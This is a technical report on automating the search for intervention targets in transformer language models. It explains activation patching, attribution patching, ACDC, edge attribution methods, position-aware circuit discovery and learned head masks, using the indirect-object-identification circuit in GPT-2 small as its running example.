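# Automating the Search for Intervention Targets in Neural Networks

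## What is being automated: from a behaviour to a place to intervene

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this research relies on interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside the network as it runs and observes how the output changes. The hard part is knowing which numbers to change. Even a small language model from 2019 has more than two thousand candidate places to intervene when it processes one short sentence. Researchers at first narrowed these down by hand, through repeated experiments, but they have since automated parts of the search with algorithms and other language models, especially since 2023. How much of the search now runs without a person depends a good deal on what one counts as part of it.

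### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns every token a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes its identity and position. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token position. Each layer reads from the stream, performs a computation, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. We can therefore speak of one component's contribution and ask what the network would do without it.

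Attention heads are the components that move information from one token position to another. At position $t$, a head multiplies the stream by a learned matrix to get a query $q_t$. At $t$ and every earlier position $s$ it uses two more matrices to get a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

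Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights for a given $t$ sum to one, and the full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at $t$. So the queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. A researcher can alter either pair separately.

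MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. An MLP layer expands the stream vector $h$ into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

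Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and the obvious finer one, the single neuron, often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. One explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a hypothesis and not an established fact, but it motivates the usual tool for finding better units, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one component. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}} z$. Training minimises

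$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, pushes most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a feature: a direction in activation space that, if all goes well, stands for one recognisable property, such as Python code that reads and writes files. Things do not always go well. The survey notes that in a poorly tuned SAE up to half of the features almost never switch on, and that many features may have no causal part in the output. The SAE also supplies no names. Someone, or something, has to work out what each feature stands for.

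### Changing an activation

An activation is the vector that one component outputs at one token position. To intervene on it, a researcher runs the network up to that component, overwrites the vector, and lets everything downstream recompute from the new value. The replacement can be all zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. Using a different prompt is most informative when the two prompts differ in a single respect, because a change in the answer then shows that the component carried information about that respect. Researchers can also add a direction to the activation instead of overwriting it, which is called steering and is usually chosen when the aim is to control the model more than to explain it.

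An intervention target is therefore a component and a token position, plus a direction where the whole vector would be too blunt.

### One circuit, found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, chooses the next word in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The probability of the correct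 name averaged only 49% because the model also gives some probability to other words. The logit difference leaves those words out by comparing only the two names.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), an audit of the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run. The two figures presumably differ because of the prompts or the scoring rule, both of which a person chooses before any search begins.

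Wang and colleagues wrote a second set of prompts to supply the replacement activations. These had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and no single answer was right. Working backwards from the logits, they replaced each head's output at the final token, one head at a time, with its output on the matching three-name sentence. This technique, which they named path patching, let the change reach the logits directly but not through later heads. Replacing the output of most heads made little difference, but replacing that of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference, and replacing that of either of two others caused a large rise.

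The team next found that the three heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. They then patched again to find which earlier heads shape the name movers' queries, and once more to find what feeds those heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses about 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

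| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Part in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | records which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
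| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final token | the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final token | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final token | "Mary" | lowers that logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final token | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

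Removing all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for the loss. A search that scored heads one at a time in the intact network would have missed most of these backup heads.

When the researchers replaced every head activation outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts, 87% of the logit difference remained. If the network finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the error rate to 23%, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John". The researchers did not establish why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer except the first is removed.

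People made several decisions along the way. They chose the task, partly because it has a clear algorithm behind it. They studied heads and left MLP layers alone, traced the name movers' queries but not their keys, and kept eight backup heads above a 2% threshold, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The replacement prompts took more than one attempt. At first the team averaged activations over ordinary IOI sentences. That average still contained the information that some name was repeated, so removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do almost nothing, and two of the seven classes would have looked irrelevant if the team had kept using those sentences.

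The most inventive decision was how to test the S-inhibition heads. The researchers suspected that these heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, so they built six sets of prompts to separate the two signals. Patching in activations from sentences with random names in the original positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using sentences with the same repeated name but the first two names swapped lowered it to −0.99, which meant that the model now preferred "John" and that position mattered more. The researchers had no score to lead them to this experiment and had to think of the two signals first.

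### The workflow, and the part that ACDC took over

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the IOI paper, was soon trying to automate this kind of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared several such investigations and found the same workflow in each:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
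2. Choose how finely to divide the network: into heads and MLP layers, say, or single neurons, with or without a separate unit for each token position.
3. Patch activations over and over, discarding every component and connection that turns out not to matter.

Researchers then go round again with slightly different prompts or units until they can say what each remaining component does.

The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), performs the third step. A person chooses the prompts, the metric, a threshold and how to divide the network. ACDC then works back from the output, cutting each connection whose removal changes the metric by less than the threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found.

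Even the third step was not fully automated. ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, because a search for components that support the right answer tends to discard heads that work against it. It was also sensitive to its settings. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, it did badly when the replacement activations came from other prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when the replacements were zeros. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had found that zeros gave noisy results. The right replacement therefore differs between networks, and in 2023 a person still had to find out which one to use. Conmy and colleagues left it to future work to explain the components and to vary the prompts to learn what each part does.

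### Scores, patterns and interventions

For automation, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into computing scores, inspecting patterns and designing interventions. In the IOI case, researchers computed scores by patching every head and recording the change in logit difference. They inspected patterns by looking at where the high-scoring heads attended and guessing what those heads did. They designed interventions by building prompts that separated name from position. The steps alternate because each result helps determine which heads to score next.

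"Score" has two meanings here. A positional score measures how much a behaviour depends on one component at one token position, and the patching results above are positional scores. An attention-shape score measures how closely a head's attention follows a fixed rule, whatever the behaviour. Wang and colleagues computed three attention-shape scores on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. These were the average attention from each token to the previous token, to its own earlier occurrence, and to the token after that occurrence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 ranked highest on the first of these scores, which supported their label as previous-token heads.

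An attention-shape score takes little compute because it requires no intervention, but it cannot show that a head matters for the task. A positional score does show that, but it doesn't show what the head does. Using both is better but can still mislead. Head 0.10 attends to repeated names in ordinary text but did not stand out on random tokens. Induction heads elsewhere copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Those in the IOI circuit have the same attention shape, but they pass on a position instead.

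### Grades of automation

A method can be "automated" in at least four senses. In the most modest sense, it runs a fixed algorithm, such as ACDC, on whatever a person gives it.

In a second grade of automation, a language model labels results in one pass. In the classical version that Barez and colleagues describe, a model such as GPT-4 reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the correlation between predicted and real activity is the description's score. Neither model picks an experiment. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failures in such pipelines, warns of a "self-referential validation loop", since language models both write the explanations and judge them. A model may also be remembering rather than analysing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating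 Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit by listing "canonical heads" from published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research.

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses its own experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026) describes a system with one loop that selects candidate features from scratch and another that refines the explanations. The system's developers believe it is the first autonomous agent to do both for language models.

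The highest grade, "fully automated", means here that a system goes from a behaviour to a tested intervention with no human choice in between. This definition is stricter than is common. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists ACDC as fully automated, which is true of the pruning once a person has chosen the prompts, metric, units and threshold. Under the stricter definition, a person may name the behaviour, but the system must do everything after that, including making those four choices. The survey also sketches an agent that could qualify. Given a model that hides a gender bias, the agent would probe the activations for gender information, choose the layers and token positions, build a steering direction and test whether the model uses it. For practical work, though, the survey recommends a pipeline that would deliberately not be fully automated, in which people define the scope, adjust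 the priorities and audit a sample of the explanations.

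## Scoring every component at every token position

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by replacing one head's output at a time and recording the change in the logit difference, an operation called activation patching. Patching every component at every token position gives a full table of scores, and most searches for an intervention target start from such a table. Exact patching is slow, so since 2023 researchers have often estimated the scores from gradients instead. Newer methods also treat token positions separately or choose a whole set of components at once.

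### Patching one activation

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the network. For example, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so its correct answer is "John".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
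2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value.

If the third run moves back towards "Mary", the activation carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{cf}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{cf}}}$$

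Here $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference in favour of "Mary". Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the counterfactual prompt and 1.0 after the patch. The score is then (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the difference. Scores can be below 0 or above 1. If the model gets a prompt wrong, the denominator can be negative, and a patch that makes the answer worse then has a positive score. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by dividing by the absolute value of the denominator.

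A researcher can also patch in the reverse direction, writing a counterfactual activation into the clean run. The score then starts at 1 and falls. A patched logit difference of 2.0 would give 0.75, meaning the patch removed a quarter of the gap. Researchers call patching clean activations into the counterfactual run "denoising" and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

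The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.

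If one head can stand in for another, however, damaging either has little effect, while restoring either is enough to recover the behavior. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit work roughly like this. Backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component still showed up, with a reduced score.

Scoring heads one at a time can also miss relevant heads in practice. Zhang and Nanda denoised each head of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, at all positions together, and flagged the heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the metric, they found both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

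### What to put in the activation's place

Zeros, averages and values from another prompt each have advantages and drawbacks.

| Replacement | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no other prompt | Zero has no special meaning to the network, and may put it in a state that no real text produces |
| Average over many prompts | Keeps what the prompts have in common and needs computing only once | The average may also be a vector that no real prompt produces, and it depends on the choice of prompts |
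| Value from another prompt | Isolates one chosen difference, using a vector that the network really does produce | Needs a well-matched prompt, and misses whatever the two prompts share |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing activations with values from another prompt in most situations. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out the components that process the leader's identity. It does not pick out components that detect a question about political leaders or restrict the answer to countries, because both prompts need them equally. Zeroing activations would pick out all of these components without distinguishing between them.

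Position-by-position patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) therefore gives both prompts in each pair the same token length. For its head-by-head patching, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (May 2026) changes the value of a fact or the definition of a rule while preserving the prompt's format and length.

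An average makes more sense when no single counterfactual prompt covers the behaviour. For gender bias, for example, each way of swapping professions and pronouns would isolate only part of the mechanism. Averages also save computation. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses fixed averages for the parts it removes, so that its circuits run without a full pass through the model to supply replacement values.

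Earlier work often produced the counterfactual run by adding random noise to the embeddings (the input vectors) of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. On factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the highest MLP scores were two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On the IOI task, noise made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although it helps on normal text. The head usually attends to the first occurrence of the name, but it largely stopped doing so under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's internal mechanisms, and they recommend word swaps.

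### The cost, and an estimate from gradients

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so scoring each of them at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 patched runs. Averaging over 500 pairs of prompts raises that to more than a million. Scoring the model's 36,864 MLP neurons in the same way would take about 553,000 runs for a single pair.

A gradient can replace nearly all of these runs. Let $a_{\text{cf}}$ be an activation in the counterfactual run and $a_{\text{clean}}$ its value in the clean run. Patching changes the activation by $a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{cf}}$. If the metric is close to a straight line over that distance, then its change is approximately

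$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{cf}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{cf}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{cf}})$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the metric responds to each number in the activation. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, and the method built on it is attribution patching. In the post that introduced it in 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out that one backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the network at the same time. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore yield an estimate for every component at every position.

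For example, an activation of two numbers might be (1.0, 2.0) in the counterfactual run and (3.0, 1.0) in the clean run, a difference of (2.0, −1.0). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is 2.0 × 0.5 + (−1.0) × (−0.2) = 1.2. Dividing by the gap of 4.0 from the earlier example gives a normalised score of 0.3. This estimates denoising because the gradient comes from the counterfactual run. Estimating noising requires the gradient from the clean run and the reversed difference.

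For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda calculates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster on a 100-token prompt. Patching each head at each position would need 120,000 runs, whereas attribution patching takes about as long as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads one position at a time.

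The estimates also add up within a layer. The score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score of a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. This does not hold across layers, where a later component depends on an earlier one.

Attribution patching tends to work reasonably well for small activations such as head outputs and badly for large ones such as the whole residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) proposes a correction. Nanda advised using attribution patching as a filter and checking the highest estimates with exact patching. False positives then do little harm because the check exposes them, but a component wrongly scored near zero never gets checked.

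### Scoring connections

High scores for two heads do not show whether one feeds the other. Finding that out requires scoring the connections between components. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of these connections, even when token positions are ignored.

ACDC, described earlier, tests connections exactly and one at a time. It keeps a pruned copy $H$ of the full network $G$, in which every deleted connection carries its value from the counterfactual prompt. A trial deletion, which turns $H$ into $H_{\text{new}}$, becomes permanent if

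$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the full network's, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Say the divergence is 0.120 and $\tau$ is 0.010. A deletion that raises the divergence to 0.126 goes ahead, whereas one that would raise it to 0.150 does not.

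ACDC is greedy, meaning it never revisits a deletion. If two connections can substitute for each other, it may delete the one it tests first and then have to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case where testing order affected the result. ACDC is also slow, because every connection needs its own forward pass.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections. (An edge is a connection in a graph.) For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is

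$$(z_u^{\text{cf}} - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z_u^{\text{cf}}$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ the gradient of the metric at the input of $v$. This works because the residual stream is a sum. Changing what $u$ contributes to the input of $v$ shifts that input by exactly $z_u^{\text{cf}} - z_u$. The algorithm sorts the connections by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

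Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested EAP on three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. EAP recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks. On the one task where they tried it, running ACDC on the connections EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone. However, EAP cannot use ACDC's usual metric, the divergence from the full network. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero and every connection would score zero.

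The same thing can happen with other metrics if the response is flat at the clean activation. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with a single-number activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. The counterfactual value is 0 and the clean value is 3. Patching would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change in activation, −3, gives the correct effect of −1.

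EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, averages in this way. (IG stands for integrated gradients.) It mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and computes the gradient at each step:

$$(z_u^{\text{cf}} - z_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x^{\text{cf}} + \tfrac{j}{m}\,(x - x^{\text{cf}})\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x^{\text{cf}}$ are the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. The result is still an estimate because the path runs between the inputs, not between the two values of each activation. The number of forward and backward passes rises to $m$, but as *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) notes, it does not depend on how many connections the network has.

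These methods all date from before 2025 but are still in use. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), a study of how steering changes a model's refusals, uses EAP-IG and calls its performance state of the art, citing a 2025 benchmark comparison. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026), a survey, describes the common practice as ranking connections by gradient scores, then confirming the top ones with patching or ablation. ACDC also still appears, for example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026).

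Exact patching remains practical when there are only a few components to test. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (September 2026) replaces single heads at single positions and compares the effect with two controls. In one, the replacement comes from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. In the other, the researchers patch the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. They attribute an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than in both controls.

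### Keeping positions apart

EAP and its successors usually give each connection one score for the whole prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), for instance, sums the scores over all positions. This discards the token position, which an intervention target needs to specify, and can distort the ranking of connections.

Suppose a connection has an effect of +0.4 at one position and −0.4 at another. The effects sum to zero, so the connection ranks below one with an effect of +0.1 at a single position. Adding absolute values instead gives 0.8, but this can still rank many small effects above one large effect. A connection with an effect of 0.05 at each of 15 positions totals 0.75 and outranks one with an effect of 0.6 at the only important position.

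Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections once with cancellation and once without, and found that the top 1% of each list differed in 17.1% of entries. Lists made by the same method from different prompt samples differed in only 3.9%. For the second problem, they compared summing absolute effects over positions with taking the largest effect at any position. Those lists differed in 17.5% of entries, compared with 3.6% for the same method on different prompt samples.

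Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each component at each position as a separate unit. Connections between components at the same position get the ordinary EAP score. Connections across positions need something new, because they run through the inside of an attention head. Using the notation from the description of attention above, the output of a head at position $t$ is

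$$z_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. An earlier position $s$ can affect this output in three ways, and PEAP scores each of them separately:

- **Value:** replace $v_s$ with its value from the counterfactual prompt and leave the attention weights alone. This tests what the head moves from $s$.
- **Key:** replace $k_s$ and recompute the attention weights. This tests how what is at $s$ affects where the head reads.
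- **Query:** replace $q_t$, but only where the head matches it against $k_s$, and recompute the weights. This tests how what is at $t$ affects how much the head reads from $s$.

Each replacement gives a new head output $z_t^*$, and the score is $(z_t^* - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} M$. The calculation inside the head is exact, including the softmax that produces the attention weights, but the effect on the rest of the network is an estimate.

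Suppose a head at position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values there are the single numbers 2, 0 and 1. Without the output matrix, the head's output is 1.5. If the counterfactual value at position 1 is 0, the output falls to 0.1. With a gradient of 0.5, the value connection from position 1 to position 3 scores (0.1 − 1.5) × 0.5 = −0.7. If the counterfactual key at position 1 instead cuts the attention weight there to 0.2, the other two weights grow to about 0.53 and 0.27, the output becomes about 0.67, and the key connection scores about −0.42.

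Scoring each position separately makes the search much larger. On IOI prompts, it gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 connections and Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, about 26 million. To build a circuit from the scores, the algorithm starts at the output for the final token. It repeatedly adds the connection with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, the algorithm removes any component that has no path back to the input.

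Haklay and colleagues first tried this on the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full network's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. PEAP found circuits about as faithful as those from position-blind EAP, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

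### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

That task is an easy case because its prompts all have the same number of tokens and the starting year is always in the same place. In most datasets, token 7 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so averaging the scores at token 7 makes little sense. Wang and colleagues had dealt with this by manually marking five roles that every IOI template shares, such as the second "John".

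Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In the war example, "war" can be the span labelled "subject", and in another prompt the two words "Black Plague" can fill the same span. The algorithm still computes scores token by token, then adds up the scores of all connections that run from one span to another and averages the totals over the prompts. To test the resulting circuit on a prompt, it translates each span back into tokens. Positive and negative effects can still cancel inside a span, so it matters where the boundaries fall.

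A language model can both write the schema and apply it. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in the following way:

1. The model sees three groups of five prompts and writes a schema for each group.
2. It then sees all 15 prompts with the three drafts and combines them into one schema.
3. It applies this schema to the prompts, assigning every token to a span. A program checks that the spans are complete and in order, reports any errors, and allows three attempts per prompt.
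4. If at least 20% of the prompts still fail, the process starts again.

A language model given only the text may group tokens that the network under study treats differently, so a second version adds a mask marking the tokens that matter most to that network. Each token's importance is the size of its embedding multiplied by the gradient of the metric at that embedding. A softmax turns these numbers into shares, and the mask marks every token whose share is above average. The language model is instructed to give a token its own span if the token is important in many of the prompts.

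Between 92% and 100% of the applications were valid, depending on the dataset and version, and between 82% and 100% matched how a person applied the same schema. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o produced too few valid applications to be usable. All three models are now old, and this report has no comparable figures for their successors.

The team compared these schemas with human-written ones on three tasks and two networks, measuring how often a circuit's top answer matched the full network's.

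| Task | Network | Schemas from the language model, compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | GPT-2 small | No significant difference with the mask; worse in small circuits without it |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Close match |
| IOI | Llama-3-8B | Slightly better |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Llama-3-8B | Comparable with the mask |

The later-year task shows why the mask helps. Both the human schema and the one written with the mask split the starting year into its first two digits and its last two, and the comparison depends on the last two. Without the mask, the language model put all four digits in one span. On Llama-3-8B, the human IOI schema may have done slightly worse because people designed it for GPT-2 small.

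A schema's spans must come in the same order in every prompt. IOI sentences that begin "Mary and John" therefore need a different schema from those that begin "John and Mary", so Haklay and colleagues had to treat them as two datasets. People still chose the prompts, the metric, the replacement values and the size of the circuit, so the approach is not fully automated under the stricter definition used here, although Haklay and colleagues describe it that way.

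Position-aware discovery has not become standard either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* computes separate EAP-IG scores for each position as a check on five models, but each connection in its circuits is either included at every position or excluded at every position. It leaves position-aware discovery to future work.

### Choosing a set of components together

All the scores so far rate components or connections one at a time, which is a weakness when several heads contribute to the same task or can compensate for each other. The alternative is to learn a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which components to patch, and evaluate those components by their combined effect. Conmy and colleagues had already adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, for comparison with ACDC in 2023.

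*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., September 2026) uses a mask to study how Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B detect changes to their own activations. The prompt lists ten candidate tokens. In some runs, the researchers add a direction representing a concept to the residual stream at one of these tokens. The model must name the altered position or answer "none". Both kinds of run use the same text, so no counterfactual prompt is needed. Activations from the altered run replace those in the unaltered run, and vice versa.

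The team wanted to find the heads that control whether the model reports a change at all. For each head $h$, the patched output at the final token is

$$z_h = z_h^{\text{unaltered}} + m_h\,(z_h^{\text{altered}} - z_h^{\text{unaltered}})$$

where $m_h$ is 1 if the mask selects the head and 0 if not. Training adjusts the mask so that patching the selected heads makes the model favour a position over "none". A second mask does the reverse, restoring unaltered outputs in an altered run so that the model answers "none".

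A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers give each head an adjustable score between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, the 32 heads with the highest scores get a mask value of 1 and the rest get 0. The backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the mask as if it were the score, so the gradient can raise or lower every head's score. The network itself does not change during training.

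The 32 heads make up 2.8% of all heads in the Qwen model, 3.1% in LLaMA and 4.2% in Gemma. On validation data, they had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers, and on held-out test data both masks worked in all three models. Although trained separately, the two masks shared 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in LLaMA and 18 in Gemma, while chance would give about five in Qwen and eight in the others.

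A mask does not show how much each selected head contributes, or whether a different set would work equally well. When a function depends on very few heads, patching heads one at a time can be enough. Zou and colleagues used this method to find the heads that determine which position the model names, and found only one or two in each model.

Masks can also depend on position. *Executable Decision Circuits* divides prompts for models that read both images and text into six roles, including the image, the question and the final position where the answer appears. A head stays active in a role only if four masks all allow it: one for the layer's attention, one for the head, one for the layer in that role and one for the head in that role. As with a schema, the search can keep a head for the question and drop it for the image. The prompt format fixes the roles in advance, so no language model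 has to find them.

### What a person still chooses

In all of these methods, people choose the metric before the computer scores anything, and that choice alone can change which components the search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When Zhang and Nanda repeated their IOI search with probability as the metric, they found only one of the two negative name movers. The logit difference can also mislead. The counterfactual run usually strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the network can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

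The counterfactual prompt determines what the scores measure. In an IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to a third name traces how the network detects a repeated name, whereas changing all the names brings out every component that handles names. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) finds that a model can also use different circuits for the same task when the prompt template changes. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, the paper suggests that one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find. A score averaged over several templates could then describe a mixture of circuits that the model never uses as a whole.

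People also decide how finely to divide the network. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse components, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving on to heads, neurons or connections where the effects are large. Zou and colleagues searched only the attention heads in a range of middle layers, which they had chosen from an earlier analysis. They tested that range in Gemma by adding nine earlier layers to the search. The added layers held 56% of the candidate heads, but only 5 of the 32 heads in one mask and 2 of the 32 in the other came from them.

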